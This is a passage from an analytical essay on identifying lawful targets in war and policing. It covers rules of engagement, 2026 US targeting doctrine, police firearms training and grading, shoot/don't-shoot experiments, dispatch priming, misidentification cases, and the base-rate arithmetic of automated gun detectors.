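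A later card for coalition troops in Iraq, who by then were fighting insurgents without uniforms, based targeting on conduct. Soldiers could engage people who committed hostile acts or showed hostile intent. The definition of positive identification stayed the same, but soldiers now had to be reasonably certain about what a driver was about to do, rather than about a tank's markings as in 2003.

NATO doctrine, which Sari quotes, similarly requires "reasonable certainty" that an entity defined by its function and position "is a valid military objective". None of these texts puts a number on the phrase, so two units can apply the same order at different levels of certainty without either knowing it. A lawyer can defend the omission because the evidence available for a tank in open country differs from the evidence for a man in a market, and a commander who can wait an hour can collect more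 evidence than one under fire.

Time pressure widens the difference. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), targets found too late for full planning "might not be characterized to the same level of detail before execution". In the most urgent cases, Sari explains, NATO leaves the whole choice to the people already fighting.

A unit can also be sincerely certain of an identification for bad reasons. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged not excessive from deaths caused by misidentification. It argues that commanders who do not understand the weaknesses of intelligence analysis, including common cognitive biases, may trust an identification too much. Requiring reasonable certainty does not correct this, because the person who must be certain relies on the faulty analysis.

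### A radar and a person

A military air-defence radar is among the easiest lawful targets to identify, because it is a military objective by nature and its transmissions reveal it. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Harpy compares a signal with a stored profile. As with Phalanx, people can make most of the legal judgments in advance, in this case by deciding which signals belong in the profile.

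Some legal questions remain after a match. If the enemy moves the radar onto the roof of an apartment block, an attack is likely to kill more people, even though the radar's signal is the same. Groups of objects raise further questions. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Each is still a tank, but it is unclear whether the commander's approval covers attacking them one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible for what the swarm did next.

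People rarely have an observable feature that settles whether they may be attacked. In a war between states, a uniform comes closest, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* maintains that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. But a soldier's status can change while he is wearing the same uniform. Suppose he fires from a ditch, is hit, drops his rifle and then reaches towards it. He is a lawful target while firing. He may be protected once he is incapacitated, but if he can still fight, reaching for the rifle may be a hostile act. Whether a fighter in civilian clothes is a lawful target to begin with depends on what he has done or which group he belongs to.

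The word "identify" obscures the difference between matching a target to a profile and classifying it in law. Sari finds that delegates to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons use the word in at least five senses, from detecting that something is there to classifying it in law as a military objective. Matching a sensor reading to a stored profile falls between these two. The ambiguity matters little for radars, because a radar that matches the profile is usually a military objective too. But a weapon could correctly match a person to its profile and still attack someone the law protects.

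### The 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine

Doctrine, which sits between the treaty and the soldier's card, sets out how staffs find, check and approve targets. The US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays its reporting. A human operator initiates every action under the existing procedures, but under the new version AI systems would start some steps themselves with human supervision.

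A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that commanders keep control of every engagement. That can be true even if a program starts the search for a target or puts a name forward, though doing so influences which people and places the officers consider. Amoussou reports no change to the legal tests or to the standard for positive identification.

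Official evidence is indirect. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces that the service released its own revised targeting doctrine on 1 May. The revision incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions that the newsletter does not list. The revised doctrine also treats dynamic targeting, the accelerated procedure for targets found late, as a process rather than a type of mission, and adds requirements on limiting and responding to civilian harm.

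Those last requirements are surprising. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, whose strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. A government can therefore change whom its forces attack without changing the treaty, and a machine built to follow the earlier orders would then need new instructions.

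### Judgement in war and in policing

Only military commanders have to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two cannot be measured in the same unit. Commanders may also have to decide whether someone belongs to an armed group, or whether carrying supplies counts as fighting. American police law does not raise equivalent questions, because belonging to a gang does not make someone a lawful target.

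Police must make other judgements that soldiers can often skip. A soldier who sees an enemy soldier in uniform, neither surrendering nor incapacitated, does not have to check conditions like those in *Garner*. The ICRC argues that he should still capture rather than kill when capture adds no risk, but the United States does not accept this as a legal duty. The duty to warn in Article 57 protects civilians, so an attacker may ambush enemy troops without warning.

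The two bodies of law are most alike in how they treat honest mistakes. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The judges acquitted him on that charge because they found his decision reasonable given what he knew. Under the resulting "Rendulic rule," courts judge soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, much as courts applying *Graham* judge police officers from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene.

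The law of war includes an explicit presumption that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt, though states dispute how strong it is. For US police, the Fourth Amendment has no separate presumption that a dark object in someone's hand is a phone. If an officer shoots because he believed it was a gun, a court decides afterwards whether that belief was reasonable.

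## How officers and soldiers are trained and tested

An officer who sees a dark object in someone's hand has no time to consult *Graham* or the department's policy, so police academies teach the law in classrooms and then have recruits practise applying it on shooting ranges, in simulators and in role-play. *State and Local Law Enforcement Training Academies' Training Topics and Instructors, 2022* (Buehler, 2025) reports that basic training at American academies averaged 806 hours. Academies typically spent 73 hours on firearms skills, 51 on criminal and constitutional law and 22 on de-escalation. About 75% of recruits trained on a use-of-force simulator, and 85% practised with non-lethal ammunition, such as soft marking rounds that show where they hit.

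The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) bases its simulator training on section 835a, the California law limiting deadly force. Students in LAPD's *Force Option Simulator* (2021) study the law's updated text and then have to apply it in scenarios. Another LAPD course, *Use of Force- Reality Based* (2023), uses virtual reality and has four set scenarios. One calls for a less-lethal weapon, one for de-escalation and one for deadly force, and the fourth comes from case law.

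Instructors on the simulator course also give students feedback on how they explain the force they chose. That helps if a shooting reaches court, but an officer can learn to explain decisions better without learning to make better ones.

### What a shooting test measures

Most officers must also pass a regular shooting test, called a qualification, to keep carrying a gun. Pennsylvania's municipal police training commission, MPOETC (2025), requires one every year. Officers fire 50 handgun rounds in two phases of 25, at distances from 1 to 25 yards. Each round scores five, three or zero points, and officers need 94 of the 125 points available in each phase. Nineteen rounds in the highest-scoring zone earn 95 points, so an officer could miss the target with the other six and still pass the phase.

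Officers on this course fire when an instructor tells them to, so they never have to decide whether force is justified. The commission lets handgun instructors add a "challenge drill", in which officers draw and shout commands, to reduce "the training scar that every draw should result in firing rounds". The shotgun course includes a small test of restraint, since anyone who fires on the word "challenge" fails.

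Pass marks vary between states. American Cop, a trade magazine, reports that Arizona requires 42 hits from 50 shots and Colorado 25 from 25. It also describes an unusual course in Burbank, California, that officers could pass only by not firing. According to Police1, qualification normally tests shooting skill, and each agency decides whether to assess judgement as well. Some tests cover both, such as a recruit pistol test from LAPD (2021) that lists judgement and decision-making beside accuracy.

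Even a realistic role-play may measure only shooting accuracy. In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, researchers put police recruits through scenarios in an empty office building and scored them by where their shots landed, with 50 points for the hips and 20 for the chest or head. In *Grip Strength and Its Relationship to Police Recruit Task Performance*, instructors tested marksmanship separately and passed or failed recruits on whether they chose suitable tactics and used as little force as possible.

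### How California grades judgement

California grades its recruits' judgement through live role-play. The state's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training has developed 13 scenario tests, including one on deadly force and one on non-deadly force. Sacramento Police Department's *Scenario Evaluator Training* (2023) explains the scoring. Examiners mark each required action as completed or not, and "they kind of did it" counts as not completed. They then read out two scripted questions, for example about the legal justification for an arrest, and may not prompt the recruit. They also rate the recruit's pace, coordination and level of response. The level of response is unacceptable if the recruit "under-reacts or overreacts relative to the demands of the situation".

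Examiners never see how many points each item is worth. The test manager can fail a recruit outright for a flagrant error, such as missing a weapon during a search or keeping a finger on the trigger throughout. Violating an individual agency's policy is not a reason to fail, so a recruit could pass while breaking a department rule stricter than state law.

Part of this test is a checklist, but the rating for level of response is as open-ended as the reasonableness test in *Graham*. Academies may not use simulators for the graded tests, and neither examiners nor recruits may record the tests, so nobody can settle a disputed grade by watching the performance again. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, criticize instructors' grades more broadly as subjective and unable to show how an officer reached a decision. For example, an instructor can see that a recruit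 fired too early, but not whether the recruit ever looked at the suspect's hands.

### One role-play from start to finish

In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) put 122 serving Canadian officers through the same role-play, one at a time. Each officer carried a pistol converted to fire a laser pulse, and wore a vest that detected hits and a belt that delivered an electric shock when the officer was shot. A chest strap measured heart rate, glasses tracked the officer's gaze, and three fixed cameras filmed the room. A police trainer stayed with the officer and played the radio dispatcher.

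The call concerned a drunk man who had broken his probation conditions. A bystander opened the apartment door and said that the man had committed an assault. The drunk man was sitting at a table with a partly hidden knife, which he eventually held to his own throat. The script barely branched. However well or badly the officer talked to him, he threw the knife on the floor and, a little later, pulled out a gun and started shooting. When the officer shot back, the bystander suddenly pointed a phone at the officer and announced that they were filming. The officer could then call for help, secure the weapons or give first aid. The scenario lasted about nine and a half minutes on average.

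Eight use-of-force trainers scored the videos after four hours of instruction. Two of them assessed each officer independently, and a third resolved any differences. They used two lists and a rating scale. The first list had 39 weighted items from earlier research, and the second had 44 yes-or-no items from the agency's scoring sheets. On the scale, they rated eight broad factors, such as threat identification and application of force, from 1 to 4. Agreement between the trainers, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on the first list and 0.74 on the second, but only 0.52 on the scale.

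Experienced trainers watching the same video therefore agreed more about specific actions than about overall quality. Although this result comes from a single scenario, it fits the legal distinction between rules and standards and supports writing a machine's requirements as specific, observable items. But graders can agree perfectly when using an incomplete checklist, such as the sentry gun's raised-hands rule.

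Baldwin and colleagues also counted two lethal errors separately. One was shooting the man while he was threatening only himself. The other was shooting the bystander with the phone, a mistake-of-fact shooting (one based on a false belief). More than a quarter of the officers made at least one.

### Training cadets where to look

Two German experiments tested whether a short course could improve such decisions. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) assigned classes of police cadets to one of two 90-minute firearms courses. The traditional course taught cadets to shoot quickly and precisely at geometric shapes. The new course taught them to watch a suspect's hands and hips, keep both eyes open, and hold the gun low so it did not block their view. Cadets in the new course practised on silhouettes and photographs of people holding various objects.

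Before and after the course, each cadet, armed with a service pistol and live ammunition, stood six metres from a life-size film of a robbery suspect. In one film the man drew a pistol, and in another he drew a harmless object such as a passport or wallet. An unscored third film kept cadets from predicting what would happen. The researchers recorded a false positive if a cadet shot an unarmed man or fired before the object was identifiable, and a false negative if the cadet had not fired within two seconds of the gun becoming identifiable.

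Sixty cadets produced usable results. Both groups started with 67% to 68% of their decisions correct. After training, the group taught where to look reached 96%, and the traditional group reached 88%. The new course's advantage was in recognizing guns. In films where the suspect was armed, 12 of its 35 cadets improved, compared with 3 of the 25 in the traditional group. Both groups improved by similar amounts at holding fire when the suspect was unarmed, possibly because the first test had itself been good practice. All the remaining errors in the newly trained group were false positives.

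Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, tested a revised course on 52 cadets, this time assigning individuals at random. An instructional video replaced the lecture, and a gas-powered replica replaced the service pistol. Cadets on the new course cut their average response time from 1,115 to 824 milliseconds, while the traditional group did not improve. Decisions changed little because the cadets already made so few errors. Across both groups, false negatives fell from seven to one, and no cadet fired in 104 decisions about unarmed suspects.

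That result depends partly on the scoring. Two cadets fired before the gun was clearly visible. Under the 2022 rules these shots would have been false positives, but Olma and colleagues classed them as false negatives. Yet firing before seeing what someone is holding can lead an officer to shoot a person with a phone. The sample is also small. Zero errors in 104 independent decisions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of nearly 3%.

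The films were also easy to judge. The suspects wore white shirts, against which a black handgun stood out, and the researchers designed every scene to have an unambiguous answer. Olma and colleagues ask whether the task was too easy, and point out that cadets did not face the stress of live ammunition. Some of the ease is hard to avoid, because examiners can mark a decision right or wrong only if they know the correct answer. Cases like that of Estevan Ramirez, whom an officer shot as he ran away with a pistol, reach a jury because people dispute the answer.

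Li and Cui reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 15 eye-tracking studies, including both German experiments. They concluded that training makes officers look in the right places and respond faster but has limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers' decisions. Faster responses help an officer facing a gunman, but they help someone holding a phone only if the officer also becomes better at recognizing the phone.

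### Training soldiers

Police and soldiers work under different laws, so the correct response to the same simulator film can differ between them. Shooting an armed man as he runs away may be an error for a police recruit but correct for a soldier whose commanders have declared the man's force hostile. Trainers must also revise the correct responses whenever the rules of engagement change.

Stress and self-control affect soldiers' decisions, as they do police officers' decisions. Heusler and Sutter cite research in which military personnel who had trained under stress were less likely to shoot an unarmed person. They also cite experiments with realistic military scenarios in which inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an action, played a considerable part in decisions to shoot. A marksmanship test in which everyone fires on command does not measure that ability.

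### From the range to the street

Officers hit the target with almost 90% of their shots in annual range tests, but average hit rates in real shootings are between 14% and 38%, according to studies that Baldwin and colleagues cite. Some of the variation comes from whether researchers count incidents or rounds. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* reports that in Dallas between 2003 and 2017, officers hit their target in 54% of shooting incidents but with only 35% of the rounds they fired. Real shootings also differ from range tests in that the target may move or shoot back. Still, the gap is too wide for a range score to reliably predict how accurately an officer will shoot in a confrontation.

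The firearms trainer Keith Hanson (2026), in *Why Passing a Police Firearms Qualification May Not Mean Readiness for a Gunfight*, argues that a qualification certifies only that an officer met an agency's minimum standard. A perfect score on a slow, static course may be less meaningful than a score of 85% on a demanding one. Hanson wants agencies to keep a minimum they can defend in court and to train most officers towards a higher standard.

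Hit rates do not measure judgement. A bullet that strikes a man holding a phone counts as a hit, and an officer who rightly holds fire does not appear in the figures. To test whether a simulator score predicts good decisions, researchers would have to compare officers' scores with what they later did on duty, including the times they did not shoot.

Realistic role-play reproduces some of the stress of a real shooting, which is the best argument for using it. In the Canadian role-play, officers' heart rates peaked at about 150 beats per minute, similar to rates in real encounters. About 88% reported tunnel vision, compared with 79% in an earlier survey of officers who had recently been in a shooting. Officers with stronger stress reactions performed worse. A role-play can therefore reveal weaknesses that a calm range test would miss, but nobody has used these results to show how often an officer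 with a given score would shoot the wrong person.

### What examiners assume about people

American academies that use scenario-based assessments require 17 of them on average, many unrelated to shooting. Examiners can accept such a tiny sample of the situations an officer may face because they presume that recruits already have common sense. An adult knows what a phone looks like from behind, that a frightened person may freeze instead of obeying, and that a toddler with a toy pistol is not a gunman. Most academies also require field training after the course, which gives experienced officers a chance to notice when a recruit lacks such knowledge.

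Examiners cannot make the same presumption about a machine. A detector might pass all 17 scenarios and then mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle, because it relied on a feature that happened to work in every test. It might also recognize umbrellas, phones and toddlers reliably, but examiners would have to establish that by testing it on far more objects, people and lighting conditions than any academy uses. They would also have more reason to look for blind spots than they do with a recruit, because every copy of the software would share them.

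## How often people misjudge a threat

To calculate how often people shoot someone harmless, researchers need to know how many harmless people were shot and how many could have been. Experimenters know both numbers because they decide who carries a gun and who carries a phone. Police departments and armies usually know only the first, since nobody records every occasion on which an officer saw a phone and rightly didn't shoot. Published error rates therefore use different denominators, so the figures of 6%, 8%, 28% and 50% below can all be correct without being comparable.

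### Realistic scenarios

In the Canadian role-play, a drunk man holds a knife to his own throat and eventually opens fire, and a bystander then pulls out a phone. Baldwin and colleagues recorded at least one lethal error by 34 of the 122 officers. Twenty-five officers (20%) shot the bystander for holding a phone, and 14 (11%) shot the drunk man while he was threatening only himself with the knife. These counts include five officers who made both errors.

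Heart rate, which doubled during the scenario, did not predict how well an officer performed. Software also used the timing of heartbeats to calculate an index of the body's fight-or-flight response. Each extra point on this index raised the odds that an officer would shoot the man with the knife by about 25%, but made no detectable difference to whether officers shot the bystander. There was no calm version of the scenario to compare against, so nobody can say how many of the errors stress caused.

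Training had mixed effects. Average performance scores rose from 50% among officers with basic training to 74% among tactical officers. Yet each step up the eight levels of training raised the odds of shooting the man with the knife by 37%, and each additional year of service raised them by 12%. Neither training nor service affected the odds of shooting the bystander. The result for training only just reached statistical significance and is based on 14 errors, so it may be due to chance. It is still evidence against the prediction in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* (Harman, Zhang and Greening, 2019) that officers with years of peacefully resolved encounters would overreact less to unlikely dangers.

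Baldwin and colleagues attribute the phone errors to a failure of pattern matching. Someone had just shot at the officer, and then a second person snatched an object from a pocket and raised it. Under pressure, people settle on the first interpretation that fits, and here that was an attack. About 91% of the officers said they had acted at least slightly on "automatic pilot".

The 20% figure comes from officers who had come under fire seconds earlier, which few officers ever experience. Only five of the 122 had used lethal force on duty. Officers would presumably make fewer errors on a calmer call involving the same phone. All 122 were volunteers from a single agency, and the sample is small enough that the true rate for this scenario could be anywhere from about 14% to 29%.

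Soldiers made similar mistakes in a smaller experiment. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, tested 24 American soldiers and marines before and after a close-combat course. Each cleared a building with a rifle that fired non-lethal training rounds, and met three role-players: an armed attacker, an aggressive unarmed person and a passive unarmed person. The two unarmed role-players obeyed every command. Before the course, all 24 fired on the attacker, six fired on the aggressive unarmed person and two fired on the passive one. One participant fired on both unarmed role-players, so seven people made at least one error.

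Before the course, 29% of the participants shot an unarmed role-player, but this happened in only 17% of their 48 encounters with an unarmed person. Either figure is a fair description, but a reader given only a percentage can't tell which one it is. After the course nobody shot an unarmed role-player. The study had no control group, however, so the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time. Biggs and colleagues also count 24 people in the final test, although they report that one was ill and missed it.

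During the course, pairs of participants fired training rounds at each other at close range. Participants were hit by 69 rounds on average and underestimated the number by about 43. They also thought the exercise was much shorter than it was. Those who had shot unarmed role-players made the largest underestimates, and Biggs and colleagues suggest that trainers could use such guesses to identify people who are not ready for duty. The study's numbers are too small to support this use. Biggs and colleagues calculate that a large underestimate multiplied the odds of having shot an unarmed person by 93, but the plausible range is from less than 2 to more than 5,000.

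### Telling a gun from a phone, and readiness to shoot

A role-play yields only a few decisions from each person, so psychologists use a simple video game, the first-person shooter task, to collect hundreds. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) describes the usual version. The player sees several street scenes in turn, and in the last one a man appears holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet, phone or camera. The player presses "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot", typically within 630 to 850 milliseconds.

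Players gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. If *p* is the probability that the object is a gun, shooting earns more points on average when

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > −40*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above one third. A player who follows the incentives will therefore shoot some men who are probably unarmed. Researchers chose these points to reflect, to some degree, the stakes that officers face, but different points would change the error rate of the same players. Half the men in the game are armed, which is also far from what an officer meets on patrol.

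Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates two causes of error. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell a gun from a phone. The other is the threshold, or how gun-like an object must look before the player shoots. If *H* is the share of armed men a player shoots and *F* the share of unarmed men, then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A player who shoots 90% of armed men and 10% of unarmed men has a sensitivity of about 2.6. So does a player who shoots 97% of armed men and 25% of unarmed men. Both distinguish guns from phones equally well, but the second is readier to shoot and makes two and a half times as many false positives.

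Signal detection theory takes no account of time. Pleskac and colleagues prefer the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that builds up moment by moment. The evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for shooting and one for holding fire, and wanders as the player takes in more of the scene. The player acts when it reaches either boundary. Three quantities determine the choice: the distance between the boundaries (α), the starting point as a fraction of that distance (β), and the average strength and direction of the evidence (δ). A fourth covers the time the player needs to see the picture and press the button. With random noise scaled to one, the probability of shooting is

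(1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα)).

A phone moves the evidence towards holding fire, so the drift rate δ is negative. If δ = −2, the boundary separation α is 1 and the start is midway between the boundaries (β = 0.5), the player shoots 12% of men holding phones. From that baseline, moving the start alone closer to "shoot" (β = 0.6) raises the figure to 19%, and weakening the evidence alone (δ = −1.5) raises it to 18%. Widening the boundaries alone (α = 1.5) cuts it to 5%, but decisions take longer.

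Response times show whether players make mistakes because they start closer to "shoot" or because they have weaker evidence. Starting closer to "shoot" makes mistaken shots faster than correct decisions to hold fire, while weaker evidence slows both. Better lighting might prevent mistakes by someone who cannot make out the object, but it would do less for someone who arrives expecting to shoot.

The same person's error rate also changes from day to day. Harman and colleagues cite experiments in which people shot more unarmed targets while trying to keep other information in mind, and others in which lack of sleep made shooting less accurate. They also describe a laboratory test in which people under threat of an electric shock were better at stopping themselves from responding when they should not, so fear does not always make performance worse.

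### Conflicting findings on race

Students and other civilians who play the shooter game under a tight deadline mistakenly shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. With a longer deadline, the gap in errors tends to disappear, but players are still quicker to shoot armed Black men and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed ones. Early researchers attributed this to a lower threshold for shooting Black men.

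Pleskac and colleagues fitted the drift diffusion model to four data sets, from 318 white students in all, and reached a different explanation. Race mainly affected the evidence players drew from what they saw. In the later experiments, a harmless object in a Black man's hand gave weaker evidence for holding fire than the same kind of object in a white man's hand. On average, players did not start out closer to "shoot" when the man was Black.

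Results for police are less consistent. Officers generally make fewer errors than civilians. *Pulling away from the trigger* (Burd, Burrow and Guyll, 2024) describes earlier work in which officers showed no racial bias in whom they shot but were slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) also found no racial bias in officers' decisions, although race did affect the starting point from which they weighed the evidence. Civilians' bias also disappeared when they were told a man's race before he appeared. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) found that officers in a realistic simulator were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones.

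The evidence of bias among students under time pressure is fairly strong. Whether officers make racially biased errors is unsettled, and these experiments could not resolve the question for actual policing, because race may also influence whom police stop and what callers report. Both the bias and the overall error rate can change. In the experiment by Burd and colleagues, participants who first wrote about their values or their purpose in life were less likely to shoot unarmed targets, without responding more slowly.

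### What officers hear before they arrive

In November 2014, a Cleveland police officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. A dispatcher had told police that a Black male on some swings was pointing a gun at people. The case is often discussed as an example of racial bias, but Johnson and colleagues point out that the report of a gun may have affected the officer's decision independently of race.

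The criminologist Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested the effect of such reports on 306 serving officers in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. Each officer stood before a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard the same call about a possible trespasser, a white man peering into the windows of a house. About a third heard nothing more. The rest also heard one of two updates, chosen at random, either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a phone. On the screen, a man with his hands in his jacket pocket then suddenly pulled out an object and pointed it at the officer. The object was a phone for about half the officers and a handgun for the others.

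| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot when he drew a phone | Officers who shot when he drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% | 100% |

One sentence from a dispatcher thus changed the false-positive rate tenfold, although all the officers assigned the phone video saw the same man make the same movement. Each percentage comes from only about 50 officers, but a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Taylor attributes the gap to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, he rejects the idea that officers always err on the side of their own safety, because correct information made them much more accurate.

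Every officer who faced a gun fired, but Taylor noticed that those who had received the update about a phone seemed to fire much later. He did not present this as a measured result, and the table does not show it. Against a real gunman, even a short delay could get the officer killed.

In Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, Taylor also says the officers seemed largely unaware of how much the dispatch had influenced them. If so, an officer's honest account of a shooting may leave out one of its main causes, so investigators also need the recording of the call.

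Dispatchers often supply such information before real shootings. Using a newspaper database of people killed by American police, Johnson and colleagues estimate that officers had information from dispatch in 64% of cases, and had heard whether the person was armed in 55%. Some of this information is wrong, because callers mistake harmless objects for weapons or, in some cases, invent a weapon to make the police come faster. A dispatcher's assessment can also influence officers after they have seen the scene for themselves. In Gillooly's research on calls about mental health and public assaults, summarized by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so. This does not show that those officers used more force.

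Each of Taylor's percentages applies to officers who face a man with a phone after hearing one particular message. A general rate would also depend on how often dispatchers are wrong. If every officer sent to a man with a phone heard one of Taylor's two updates, and one update in ten wrongly mentioned a gun, officers would shoot about 12% of these men. They would shoot 34% if half the updates wrongly mentioned a gun.

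### Police shootings in Philadelphia

Few American cities have published a careful count of mistaken shootings. Philadelphia is an exception. Its police commissioner asked for an outside review after police shootings rose while violent crime was falling, and the Justice Department's COPS Office published the result in 2015 as *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department*. The review covered all 364 occasions between 2007 and 2013 on which an officer shot at a person, including shots that missed. These shootings involved 382 suspects.

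Fifty-nine of the suspects were unarmed. In 29 of these cases, the officer mistook a harmless object, such as a phone, or a movement, such as tugging at a waistband, for a sign of a weapon. The reviewers call these mistake-of-fact shootings "threat perception failures". In another 20 cases, the officer was in a physical fight with the suspect and often reported that the suspect had tried to take the officer's gun. Of the remaining ten cases, six involved toy guns, three involved unarmed companions of armed suspects, and one was an accidental shot.

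"Unarmed" and "misjudged" are therefore different categories, and the number of mistakes depends on which cases reviewers include. Adding the toy-gun cases would raise it from 29 to 35. The reviewers counted another 12 suspects with BB guns as armed, though officers may well have mistaken some of those guns for firearms. Biggs and colleagues cite a figure that 11% of deaths from police use of lethal force involve an unarmed person, but that figure may also combine mistakes about weapons with fights.

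The 29 failures involved 8.1% of the 356 suspects whose race and armed status the reviewers could establish. The share was 8.8% among Black suspects (25 of 285) and 3.1% among white suspects (1 of 32). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more case among the white suspects would have doubled their rate. The share was 5.2% when all the officers who fired were white and 11.6% when all were Black. The reviewers warn against reading too much into such small numbers.

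Of the suspects police shot at, 8.1% were harmless people mistaken for armed ones. This is not the probability that an officer will shoot a harmless person. Calculating that would require also counting everyone who reached for a phone or hitched up their trousers in front of an officer and came to no harm. The 29 errors would mean a false-positive rate of nearly 3% if there were a thousand such people in those seven years, and about 0.003% if there were a million. The department had no record of how many there were. The review also doesn't measure false negatives, because the database didn't include cases in which an officer failed to notice a gun and did not fire.

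Studies that count only deaths also leave out people who were shot at and survived, even though an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun and fires has made the same mistake whether or not the shot kills anyone. *Civilians Killed by Police in 2015* looks for racial bias in threat perception failures across 990 fatal shootings in the United States. In Philadelphia, police killed 23% of the suspects they shot at, wounded 47% and missed the rest, so a study limited to deaths would have left out more than three-quarters of them.

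### Misidentification in war

Military figures usually count victims rather than decisions. CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyses military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, meaning that troops attacked civilians they mistook for military targets. This contradicts the common assumption that civilians mostly die as bystanders to attacks on real targets. Analysts cannot tell from this share how often troops were wrong, because they would also need the total number of people troops judged, including those they left alone.

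Several of CNA's cases resemble Taylor's experiment. In May 2011, insurgents had attacked an observation post in Kunar province every day for a week when soldiers there saw four figures on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging. One appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and their commander approved an attack. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17.

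American pilots made a similar error near Basra in 2003. They noticed orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel that coalition forces displayed to prevent friendly fire. A controller told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked a British unit, killing one soldier and wounding four.

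More time to observe does not always prevent mistakes. In February 2010 a Predator drone crew watched a convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack on a US team, and the crew assumed that the vehicles belonged to the enemy. Trained analysts studying the same video often gave less aggressive descriptions and reported that children were present. Their reports might have corrected the mistake, but they had no direct contact with the soldiers deciding whether to attack, who relied on the drone crew's account and did not know about the children. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

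Friendly fire casualties are a poor measure of how often people misidentify targets, because one mistake can kill many people. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, 19 of 109 US casualties (17%) came from American or allied fire. More than half of those 19 may have come from one incident at Nasiriyah, where US fire killed at least ten marines. An American pilot who had been told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge attacked their company at least eight times.

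It is not always clear that the error was human. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq wrongly classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot's operator was not monitoring that information. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. CNA lists the case as an example of fallible human judgement, though the system made the first misidentification.

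## How often automated detectors misjudge a threat

A gun detector gives each object it picks out in an image a class, such as "handgun", and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers train it on labelled pictures until guns tend to score high and everything else scores low. Someone then chooses a cut-off, and the system raises an alarm for any object that scores above it.

The detector's score can be read as a probability only if it matches real outcomes. Of all the objects that score 0.9, nine in ten should turn out to be guns. Engineers call such a detector calibrated. Calibration depends on where the detector is used. If half the pictures in a test contain guns, a score of 0.9 may be about right in that test but much too high in a school corridor, where almost nobody has a gun.

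### The base rate and the cut-off

Suppose a detector finds 95% of visible guns and wrongly flags one unarmed person in 10,000. It scans a million people, two of whom have a visible gun. On average it raises 1.9 true alarms (2 × 0.95) and 100 false ones (999,998 ÷ 10,000), so a guard who answers an alarm will find a gun about one time in 54. In general, if *s* is the share of guns the detector finds, *f* the share of unarmed people it flags and *b* the base rate, then

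share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

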